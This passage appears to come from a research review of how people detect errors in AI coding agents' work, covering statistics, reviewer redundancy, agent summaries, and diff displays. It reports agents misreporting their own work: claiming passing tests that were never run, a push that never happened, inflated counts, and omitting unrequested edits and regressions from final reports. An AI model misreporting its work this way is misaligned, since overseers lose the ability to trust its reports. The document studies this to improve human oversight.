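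In this experiment, the correlation between people's success on one of their two defects and on the other seems to have been small. The figures that Dissanayake and colleagues report imply that 6 people resolved both defects, 16 resolved one and 13 resolved neither. If success on one defect were unrelated to success on the other, about 17 people would have resolved exactly one.

The differences between defects matter much more, since the success rate ranged from 8% to 75% across the six defects. If researchers use those six rates to estimate how often similar people resolve silent defects in general, the interval is about 15% to 64%. Even this interval assumes the six defects are a fair sample of those that agents produce.

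A mixed model takes account of people and items together. It is a regression that includes an adjustment for each person and each item:

log-odds of a catch = baseline + effect of the condition + person's skill + item's ease

Researchers fit a model that estimates how much people vary and how much items vary. More variation usually widens the interval around the baseline. Kaufman and Murali used this kind of model for their assertions. Dissanayake and colleagues compared their two rounds with a simpler regression that adjusted for differences between defects and for repeated attempts by the same person.

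Researchers can estimate d′ in the same way. According to *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory*, the usual signal detection model is equivalent to a probit regression, a standard regression for yes-or-no answers. The model can therefore include differences between people, differences between items and even response times.

### How many judgements a comparison needs

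Suppose a new way of displaying diffs raises the catch rate from 40% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result (at the usual 5% level), researchers need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 94

or roughly 95 independent judgements with each display. For a rise from 40% to 50%, they would need about 385 with each.

With 35 judgements per display, the chance of detecting the rise to 60% is about 40%. An observed difference must be at least about 23 percentage points to be significant, which is more than the true difference of 20. Small studies that report a significant improvement therefore tend to exaggerate it.

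Researchers can compare two displays more precisely with the same number of judgements if every reviewer uses both displays and different reviewers see each seeded fault in each display. Differences in reviewer skill and fault difficulty then affect the two displays about equally.

Individual scores need many items too. With 20 edits of each kind, the difference of 0.44 between Ana's d′ and Ben's has a standard error of roughly 0.64, so it could easily be luck. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) give another reason for long tests in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. A person's score on realistic work depends heavily on which tasks they get, because people who do well on one task often do badly on another.

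### When faults are rare

Half of Ana's and Ben's edits were faulty, but in ordinary work the share may be much lower. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment, published by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, in which people missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

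Later studies found the effect with letters, X-ray images of baggage, mammograms and road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too, so experience doesn't seem to prevent it.

Most of the low-prevalence effect comes from a shift in people's criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that there was no target (a standardised difference of 1.80), while their sensitivity didn't reliably change (0.13). The average criterion shift may be somewhat smaller than 1.80, because small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

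In the 2005 experiment, the share of targets found fell from 93% to 70%. If d′ stayed the same, the criterion c rose by about 0.95. If Ana's criterion rose by the same amount when only one edit in 100 was faulty, her catch rate would fall from 60% to 24% and her false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1%, even though she could tell faulty edits from sound ones as well as before.

Becoming stricter can be sensible. Among 1,000 edits with 10 faults, Ana's old criterion would catch 6 faults but produce 99 needless objections. The stricter one would catch 2 or 3 faults and produce about 13. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold. If we leave out the benefits of right answers, it says to object when what the reviewer sees is at least β times as likely in a faulty edit as in a sound one, where

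β = (number of sound edits ÷ number of faulty edits) × (cost of a needless objection ÷ cost of a missed fault).

Suppose missing a fault is 20 times as bad as objecting needlessly. If one edit in ten is faulty, β is 0.45, so a reviewer should object even when the evidence slightly favours the edit. If one in 100 is faulty, β is about 5, and she should object only when the evidence of a fault is fairly strong.

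A study in which half or more of the items are faulty, as in *Looks Fine to Me*, therefore probably overstates the share of faults people catch in ordinary work. Its d′ should carry over to ordinary work better than its catch rate. It's hard to say how large the overstatement is for reviews of agents' edits, because the experiments on rare targets mostly used pictures and simple displays.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the criterion shifted more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some tasks, including one with road hazards, it shifted only with this feedback. Code reviewers seldom learn straight away whether they were right to approve an edit, so the effect may be weaker for them. In some classification tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and stretched a category to include doubtful cases as it became rare. A reviewer who rarely sees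 a serious fault might likewise start objecting to variable names.

Lapses of attention may also explain some of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A reviewer whose mind is wandering has hardly judged the edit, so her miss doesn't come from judging it acceptable by a strict standard.

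Seeding many faults can itself change how people review. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a project that tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. Only inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms. A test full of seeded faults could similarly lead reviewers to catch more faults and flag more sound edits by mistake. To measure this, researchers could give two groups the same seeded faults mixed with different numbers of sound edits.

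### Estimating the faults nobody found

The agent's log doesn't show which edits are wrong, so the reviewers and the researchers may miss some of the same faults. There are two ways to estimate how many.

One is to use the seeded faults as a yardstick, as programmers did in the 1970s to estimate how many bugs their testing had missed. Suppose researchers add 20 faults to an agent's code, and reviewers find 8 of these and 6 natural ones. The reviewers found 40% of the seeded faults. If they also found 40% of the natural ones, there were 15 natural faults and 9 are still in the code. In general, with S seeded faults, s of them found, and n natural faults found,

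N = S × n ÷ s.

This estimate is rough even when the method works as intended. The 95% interval for 8 out of 20 is 22% to 61%. Since reviewers found 6 natural faults, that interval implies a total of 10 to 27, and this range doesn't account for chance in how many they found.

The bigger risk is that the seeded faults are easier to find than the natural ones. If reviewers find only 20% of the natural faults, there were 30, not 15. Researchers can reduce this risk by copying mistakes the same agent has made elsewhere. They also have to confirm that the 6 natural faults are real, since each false alarm they count raises the estimate by 2.5 faults.

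The other method, capture–recapture, needs no seeded faults. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by catching animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. In a code review, each reviewer's list of faults counts as one catch. If one reviewer finds n₁ faults, another finds n₂, and m faults are on both lists,

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

Say Ana finds 10 faults, Ben finds 8, and they have 4 in common. Ben found 4 of Ana's 10, which suggests that he finds about 40% of all faults and that the total is about 20 (8 ÷ 0.4). Together they found 14, so about 6 faults were missed by both. This method fails if the lists have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero. The Chapman version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each person found and m is the number both found, avoids this and gives a total of about 19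 here.

According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues introduced the method to software inspection. They applied it to 13 reviews of requirements and designs, but nobody knew how many defects those documents contained. Briand and colleagues later tested such estimates on four documents, after putting back 15 to 29 known defects in each. Twelve professionals took part in one experiment and 13 in another.

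The simple formula works only if the reviewers search the same material independently, each reviewer is equally likely to find every fault, and researchers can tell when two reports describe the same fault. Real reviews can break all of these conditions:

| What happens | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| The reviewers compare notes before they report | Too low, because their lists overlap more |
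| Some faults are much harder to find than others | Too low, because both reviewers find the easy ones |
| The reviewers divide the files between them | Too high, because their lists overlap less |
| Researchers count two descriptions of one fault as two faults | Too high, for the same reason |
| False alarms stay on the lists | Usually too high |

Unequal difficulty is probably the most common of these problems. Suppose there are 20 faults, and both reviewers catch 75% of the easier half and 8% of the harder half. Each finds about 8.3 faults on average, and about 5.7 of these are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 12, so the reviewers would think they had found nearly everything when they had missed almost half.

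More elaborate versions allow for such differences. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them into four types, depending on whether the faults differ in difficulty and whether the people differ in skill. These versions usually need more reviewers. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four reviewers as the minimum for useful capture–recapture estimates. No version can count a fault that the reviewers had no chance of finding, such as the date bug in the year-end report when the reviewers see only the diff.

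### What more reviewers add

If three reviewers each catch 40% of the faults and work independently, all three miss 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of the faults, so together they catch 78%. This calculation is correct only if all faults are equally hard to find. Otherwise it overstates how much extra reviewers help.

Suppose again that half of the faults are easy and half are hard, and that a reviewer has a 75% chance of catching each easy fault and an 8% chance of catching each hard one. Three reviewers would together catch 98% of the easy faults but only 22% of the hard ones, or about 60% overall. Using the average catch rate of about 41% for every fault would give an estimate of 80%, but the team would need 11 such reviewers to reach that. For the hard faults, a better test or a written list of pay rules would probably help more than a fourth reviewer.

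False alarms add up too. If each of three reviewers objects to 10% of sound edits, at least one of them will object to 27%. The team could act only on objections that at least two reviewers share, which would cut false alarms to about 3%. But if each reviewer catches 40% of the faults, this rule would reduce the team's catch rate to 35%, lower than one reviewer's alone. The team would do better to let any reviewer raise a concern and then have the others check it.

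These calculations also assume that people work as hard with colleagues as they do alone. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that tested this with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. They flew a simulated aircraft while an automated aid announced events and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. People could have discovered all twelve errors from their gauges and map.

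On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crew size made no significant difference to either. If each person had missed 31% of the unannounced events and the partners had watched independently, a pair would have missed about 0.6 of the six. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) also reports this experiment.

The result doesn't show that a second person is useless, because only the pilot could press the buttons and the co-pilot was also busy with multiplication problems. A co-pilot who noticed something had to tell the pilot, just as a colleague who spots the new rounding rule has to tell the person merging the code. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced the number of wrong instructions that people followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but it didn't reduce the number of events they missed. Merely telling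 people that they must verify the aid's instructions had no clear effect on either kind of error.

A second person may add little if both people expect only the team to be evaluated. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants checked an automated system either alone or with a partner. Partners who expected only the team to be evaluated each made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' results combined, these teams did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and teams did better than individuals. For a payroll team, this suggests recording what each reviewer checked as well as whether two people approved the change.

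People may also relax when the other checker is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Gizmodo reported that they found fewer defects if they believed a capable robot had already inspected the boards. An AI reviewer that checks the agent's code first could have the same effect on people who check it afterwards, so researchers shouldn't assume that its catches simply add to those people would make without it.

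Researchers can measure what a second reviewer adds by comparing real pairs with nominal pairs, which combine the results of two people who worked alone. A nominal pair counts as catching every fault that either person found. Suppose single reviewers catch 40% of the faults, nominal pairs 55% and real pairs 45%. If reviewers caught faults independently and all faults were equally hard to find, pairs would catch 64%. Nominal partners never influence each other, so the drop from 64% to 55% comes from faults that most people find hard. The further drop to 45% comes from how people behave when they know someone else is checking.

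## How agents' summaries and action traces affect error finding

Reviewers have usually read the agent's own account of its work before they open the diff. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites those interviews as evidence that developers rely more on summaries and spot checks than on full traces. Which errors reviewers find may therefore depend on what the agent's account contains and how the software presents it.

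### What a reviewer gets to read

Magentic-UI, an experimental program from Microsoft Research, shows most of what such an account can include. Its agent uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. The program first displays a plan, which the user can edit. As the agent works, the program adds screenshots, a description of each action, and summaries of groups of actions. It ends with an answer and an overview of the process. Coding agents provide much the same things, with edited files and commands in place of web pages.

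Any of these parts could hide the new overtime rounding in the payroll program.

| Part of the account | What the payroll reviewer might read | How it can hide or misstate a change |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Fix month-end dates, then run the tests" | The agent wrote it before deciding to touch overtime |
| Action list | "Edited the helper file", at step 31 of 59 | It names the file but not the altered rule, and few people read that far |
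| Intermediate summary | "Updated shared date handling" | It counts the overtime edit as date work |
| Screenshot | The top of the helper file | The overtime line is further down |
| Final answer | "Month-end bug fixed, all tests pass" | It leaves out overtime, and the agent may not even have run the tests |

### What agents' accounts leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' final reports with the logs of their actions in 5,115 real sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the session's actions.

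That figure makes the reports look worse than they are. The actions include every file the agent read and every search it ran, and a report doesn't need to mention most of these. The researchers also matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all six files" would cover only one of six edits. By this count, a report with four claims about 59 actions can't cover more than 7% of them. The average is higher because some sessions were short. Coverage is low mostly because the reports are brief, and it doesn't measure how often they leave out a change that matters.

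Their other main finding is that reports can drift towards the agent's plan. For 2,327 sessions, they reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then calculated

drift = share of the report's steps that appear in order in the plan − share that appear in order in the log.

A positive score means that the report resembles the plan more than the work. The median score was zero, so this wasn't generally the case. But scores were higher when agents departed further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55), and differences in length explained very little of this. If the payroll agent planned to test half hours of overtime and then didn't, its report might still mention the test. The measure can't identify which statement is wrong, and it is coarse because a typical report has only four steps.

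Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also checked some claims by hand. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push. A language model had labeled the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. When the researchers labeled 99 of those claims themselves, their labels matched the model's only 56% of the time, so they drew no conclusions from the share of claims it labeled unsupported.

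*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate from the same collection of sessions. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records of the work, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%).

These claims often accompanied real work. One agent added four items to a list of six and reported that the list now had 14. Another ran a tool that checks code for errors, kept only the output line confirming that the tool had checked 236 files, and reported "All clean." A third correctly reported that a service was healthy, but the healthy version was an older one without the agent's fix.

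A report can pass this kind of check and still leave out the most important change. If the payroll summary describes only the date fix, every statement in it may be true. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building and improving other agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash recorded four results that got worse in the version it delivered but mentioned none of them in its final report.

*AgentSWE* also suggests that reports of completed work need the most checking. All nine reports that the records didn't support described the work as complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

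### Pull-request descriptions that don't match the code

Colleagues who never see the trace may depend on the pull request's description. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents. Software scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of changed code, whether the agent had changed the types of file the description mentioned, and whether the wording suited the type of task. By this score, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were badly inconsistent with the code.

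The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. Of these, 45.4% described changes that weren't in the code, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only placeholder or generic text.

The 1.7% is a poor estimate of how often a description leaves out something like the overtime line. The score missed 45% of the descriptions that Gong and colleagues had labeled as clearly mismatched. A payroll description that mentioned only dates would probably score well, since its length, file types and wording would all suit the pull request.

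*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were on average very similar in meaning to their diffs, slightly more so than people's descriptions were to theirs. This is good evidence that agents usually describe the right task, but a similarity score for the whole description would barely change if the agent left out one line.

Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with badly inconsistent descriptions and 80.0% of the others. They may have rejected the inconsistent ones because the work was unfinished, rather than because they noticed the mismatches. More than half of the inconsistent pull requests came from GitHub Copilot, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% for inconsistent pull requests and 82% for the others. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and for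 phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some of the inconsistent pull requests contained little finished work.

### Errors people missed in an ordinary trace

Unlike the studies above, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) observed people reading an agent's account of its work, in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

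In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, save a website's tuna appetizer recipes to a file, and calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

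The most common aquarium error was small but changed the answer. The agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. This happened in six attempts, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching.

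These results are for the person and the agent together, so they don't show how often people overlooked an error. The three participants who noticed the estimated price still didn't get the right answer. Two participants noticed a problem and chose to accept it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The other saw that a recipe was missing but thought five were "probably good enough".

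The one wrong pizza order is closer to a real miss. The participant had added two side dishes and believed the log, which listed three items in the cart when the cart actually held two.

Many participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final result. Some looked further only when something in the result seemed odd, so they would have no reason to check an estimated price that looked like any other.

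### Three shorter versions of the trace

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three ways to summarize a trace. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The cited summary explained the answer in prose and linked its statements to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, and the agent's assumptions, for example that a museum membership didn't need to cover guests.

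Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged answers the agent had already produced. Each design came with three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. Participants could say that an answer was correct, that it was incorrect, or that there wasn't enough information. For some tasks, the researchers also counted "not enough information" as right. The full trace was always available.

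| Design | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

All 12 participants also recognized that the correct answer shown with the specification was correct, so the specification didn't just make people more suspicious. But each design was tested on different tasks, and the specification's two wrong answers may have been easier or harder to spot than the other designs' wrong answers. With so few tasks and participants, the ranking is promising but tentative.

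Even if the ranking is right, the specification may have worked partly because participants checked the original trace more often when using it. They opened the trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited summary. Some found it hard to connect the separate requirements to what the agent had done, and one said they "had to go check the whole trajectory".

### More confidence in the same misses

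The third study combined the most successful design with the trace. Its interface linked each requirement and assumption to highlighted text and screenshots, and added a short summary with citations. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with an ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and tasks. Participants could browse the web freely and had about five minutes per task.

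Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations (Hedges' g), with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the study can't show whether the interface helped or hurt.

The published figures also imply that the whole improvement came from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. They rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. With each interface, they rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers.

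It did seem to change how confident they were. The table gives their average confidence out of 7, with the number of judgements in brackets.

| Participant's verdict | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 (22) | 4.71 (24) |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 (11) | 4.82 (11) |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 (13) | 4.23 (13) |

With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer tended to be less sure than people who accepted a correct one. With the new interface, the two groups were about equally sure. A team that sent cases to a second reviewer when the first was unsure would probably catch some of the errors missed with the ordinary trace, but few of those missed with the new interface.

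The rise from 3.64 to 4.82 has a g of 0.85, but its interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. The calculation also treats the 22 judgements as independent, although they came from only 12 participants, so the true effect could be much smaller.

Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer averaged 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. The interval for this difference also includes zero. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have made the difference between the interfaces smaller than it would be in everyday use.

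### Why a reasonable process persuaded people

In the second study, six of the 12 participants explained at least one mistaken acceptance by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". These participants compared the agent's steps with what they would have done, and the steps often matched.

A flowchart of the agent's actions helps people find missing steps. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child, which the task required. The flowchart doesn't help much with finding steps the agent carried out badly, because a box labeled "look up youth price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

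The payroll trace would be persuasive for the same reason. The agent searched for the date code, edited the files that use it and ran the tests, as a competent colleague would. It made the change to overtime during one of those steps.

Visible evidence also persuaded people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because they could see the information they would have relied on themselves. Others didn't open every screenshot when several supported the same point. Another complained that an agent's citations steer readers toward the sources it used, so they don't see a better source that it never consulted.

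The lists of requirements and assumptions address part of this problem, because they show what the agent took for granted and what it couldn't find. But they can also repeat the agent's mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared the lists by hand but followed the agent's reasoning even when it was wrong, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence seen in the third study.

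Participants in that study often checked the parts easiest to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. In the aquarium task, the total could be correct for the prices used even though one price was a guess.

### Showing the pages the agent relied on

People might be better at finding errors if the software showed them the original evidence instead of describing it. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tested a program that does this for agents that search the web. A language model picks out the pages that the agent's answer depended on. The program reopens them with the agent's filters and searches applied, and highlights the relevant parts. Across 96 tasks, agents visited an average of 5.2 pages per task, and the program selected an average of 2.4.

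Fourteen participants checked eight answers, half of them wrong, alternating between HANSEL and an interface that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both interfaces included the full trace. Participants had to submit the correct answer, not just reject a wrong one.

| | Answer with source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted the correct answer | 42 of 56 (75%) | 46 of 56 (82%) |
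| Did so when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (61%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Average time when correct | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Average confidence out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time savings and the rise in confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy wasn't. Some participants only checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected. In the third Magentic-UI study, confidence also rose without a reliable improvement in accuracy.

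The recordings also show that, in the tasks they got right, people using HANSEL began with its selected pages about 96% of the time and never with an independent search. With source links, they began with an independent search about 24% of the time. HANSEL's selection clearly guided people's attention, but it doesn't seem to have made them worse at finding errors in this study.

Many of the errors would have been visible on the selected pages. If the agent searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the reopened page would show Highland Park. A selection is riskier when it leaves out the page with the error, but Zhang and colleagues didn't vary which pages it left out. Their program left out about 14% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary.

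### Involving people before and during the work

In all of these tests except the first Magentic-UI study, people checked the work after the agent had finished. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies by having 48 people supervise agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they were involved in it.

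The choice of strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions people encountered than how well they corrected those actions once they were visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's success at intervening didn't improve as much.

Counting only the errors left at the end would overstate how much a plan helps people notice errors, because reading a plan can also help them prevent errors. For example, a payroll colleague who reads the plan and tells the agent to leave shared files alone may prevent the overtime change without getting any better at spotting it in a diff.

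Participants said that their decision to intervene depended partly on recognising that a risky moment needed their judgement. A pause button is little help to someone who sees "Edited the helper file" and has no reason to think the edit is unusual.

### Whether a summary draws attention away from what it omits

Summaries have benefits. HANSEL's users finished about a fifth faster, and several participants in the first Magentic-UI study said summaries helped them work out what had happened when they returned to a task. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026), which analysed 80,000 pull requests, found that developers value statements of purpose and explanations of code because they preserve the reasons for a change. Someone answering a call about a payslip months after the change may need those reasons more than the diff.

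A summary may also make people less likely to notice what it leaves out. If the payroll summary mentions only dates, a reviewer may look for date errors and miss the overtime line, which she might have noticed if she had read the diff without a summary.

No study here directly tests how an agent's summary affects whether people find its errors. Research on agents' reports and pull-request descriptions shows that they can be incomplete or false, but not how this affects readers. The Magentic-UI studies and HANSEL measure how people perform with different displays, and HANSEL also records where they look. None of them compares how people do on the same error when the summary mentions it and when it doesn't. Some participants trusted a wrong log or a reasonable process, which makes it plausible that summaries keep people from finding errors, but we can't tell from their stories whether they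 would have found the error without the summary.

A direct test would need three groups of reviewers, all with the payroll diff. One group gets no summary, another gets a summary of the date fix only, and the third gets a summary that also mentions the new rounding. The results might look like this:

| Summary | Reviewers who report the new rounding |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Date fix only | 8 of 40 (20%) |
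| Date fix and new rounding | 30 of 40 (75%) |

The drop from 40% to 20% would be the harm from the incomplete summary, and the rise from 40% to 75% would be the benefit of the complete one. A study with only the last two groups would find a large difference but couldn't show how much of it came from each effect.

The diff should also contain a second unrequested edit that neither summary mentions, such as a change to sick pay. If the group that reads about overtime misses the sick-pay change more often than the group with no summary, even an accurate summary can draw attention away from changes it leaves out.

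People with a summary may miss more errors simply because they finish sooner and read less. To test this, researchers could let half of each group stop when they like and have the other half review for a fixed 20 minutes. If people with the incomplete summary miss more errors only when they can stop early, a team could keep the summary and set a minimum time for reading the diff. If they miss more in both cases, the summary is affecting where they look, and the team might ask reviewers to read the diff first.

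## How diffs, highlighting, animation and tests affect noticing

Reading the diff before the agent's summary helps only if the important line stands out in the diff. The payroll diff contains the new overtime rule, but the way software computes and displays a diff can make that line look like dozens of harmless ones.

### How software computes a diff

A diff program usually treats a file as a list of lines. It looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of lines that appear in both versions in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. It leaves those lines plain and marks the other lines in the old version as removed (usually in red) and the other lines in the new version as added (usually in green).

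Suppose the overtime code has four lines:

| Old version | New version |
|---|---|
| read the hours | read the hours |
| round(hours × 4) ÷ 4 | floor(hours × 4) ÷ 4 |
| multiply by the hourly rate | multiply by the hourly rate |
| return the pay | return the pay |

Three lines match, so the diff marks one line as removed and one as added. To find the longest series, the program can compare longer and longer pieces of the two files. Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest series shared by the first i old lines and the first j new lines, with L = 0 if either piece is empty. If old line i and new line j are identical,

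L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1.

Otherwise, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1). For files of m and n lines, the diff marks m + n − 2L(m, n) lines, which here is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2. Most programs use faster methods that are also designed to mark as few lines as possible.

The calculation doesn't account for what a line does, so a corrected typo in a comment looks just like a new pay rule. Many tools then compare the words within a changed line. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, an experimental text editor that aligns the old and new wording and colours only the words that differ. In the overtime line, it would colour "round" and "floor".

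### How a diff can bury an important line

A diff only matches lines that appear in the same order in both versions, so it shows moved text as removed from one place and added in another. Suppose the agent moves a 30-line overtime function below 50 other lines and changes one line inside it. The diff marks 30 lines red and 30 green, and the changed line looks the same as the 29 that only moved. To find it, the reviewer has to compare the two blocks herself. If both blocks don't fit on one screen, she has to remember one while reading the other, which a diff normally spares her.

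Reformatting causes a similar problem. If the agent puts 40 lines inside a new condition, it usually indents them all, and a strict comparison marks every one as changed. Many tools can hide spacing changes, leaving only the condition and any lines with real edits. But in Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop or a condition, so hiding spacing changes can also hide a change in what the program does.

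In diffs of ordinary prose, the clutter often comes from rewording. Tang, Meininger and colleagues (2026) argue in *NaturalEdit* that when a model rewrites a whole description of some code, developers can't tell the intended changes from incidental ones. Their program instead makes targeted edits to the description and shows them in red and green. The 20 developers who tried it felt more confident and in control, but that doesn't show that they caught more unwanted changes.

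Chatbots often return a revised draft without marking the changes, so the writer has to compare it with the original to find them. Laban and colleagues surveyed 64 professionals, and 17% said they copied the whole new version.

A diff can also mix unrelated edits. A payroll reviewer who has just accepted 30 coloured lines as parts of the date fix has some reason to assume the next one is part of it too. If the agent had put the overtime edit in its own pull request, she would have had to ask what it was for.

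### File order

Code-review tools usually list changed files alphabetically. In the five-file experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the discount fault when its file came first, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. Position made no clear difference to how many people found the other fault.

On average, the first file was on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Afterwards, the researchers pointed out both faults and asked participants whether file position had affected their chances of finding them. For each fault, about three quarters said it had not. They had little basis for an answer, since each person had seen each fault in only one position.

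Real projects show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Fregnan and colleagues found that later files in pull requests received fewer comments. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and found that the share of files that later needed bug fixes rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth.

That small rise may have little to do with reviewers' attention. Alphabetical order tends to put different kinds of file in different positions, and only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file. A later bug fix may also be unrelated to the lines the reviewer saw.

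Rahman and colleagues found a clearer effect of pull request size. Each additional file lowered the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. If that held, ten more files would lower the odds by about 60%. But files that received more comments were no less likely to need bug fixes later, so comments are a poor measure of whether reviewers noticed what mattered.

In their earlier survey of 1,355 developers, only 10.2% considered alphabetical order the best, and many wanted tools to group files that depend on each other. Other researchers have proposed putting the files with the largest changes first. But every order puts some file last. The overtime edit is only one line long, so sorting by size could put its file near the end of the payroll reviewer's list. Sorting by how well each file matches the pull request's description could do the same.

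### Animated changes

Software can also replay an edit as an animation, so that people see the old text turn into the new. Change-detection tests hide the moment of change by showing a blank screen between versions, and an animation in effect makes that moment visible again.

Wu and Masson (2026) tested this in *AInimation* with 16 people aged 18 to 26. Participants read a prompt containing a text or image, watched the AI's response replace it, and estimated on scales from 0 to 10 how many words or objects the AI had removed and how many it had added. They needed to watch only one part of the material.

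In the animated condition, deleted characters faded out on a red background and new ones faded in on green. In the other condition, the finished response appeared instantly, without any marks. The response disappeared three seconds after the animation ended or would have ended, so total viewing time was the same in both conditions. The error was how far off a participant's count of removals was, plus how far off their count of additions was.

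| What the AI did | Average error, animated | Average error, instant |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the grammar of a text | 1.88 | 7.75 |
| Made an image containing corrected text | 2.06 | 5.81 |
| Corrected text taken from an image | 4.12 | 6.19 |
| Added and removed objects in an image | 0.31 | 1.31 |

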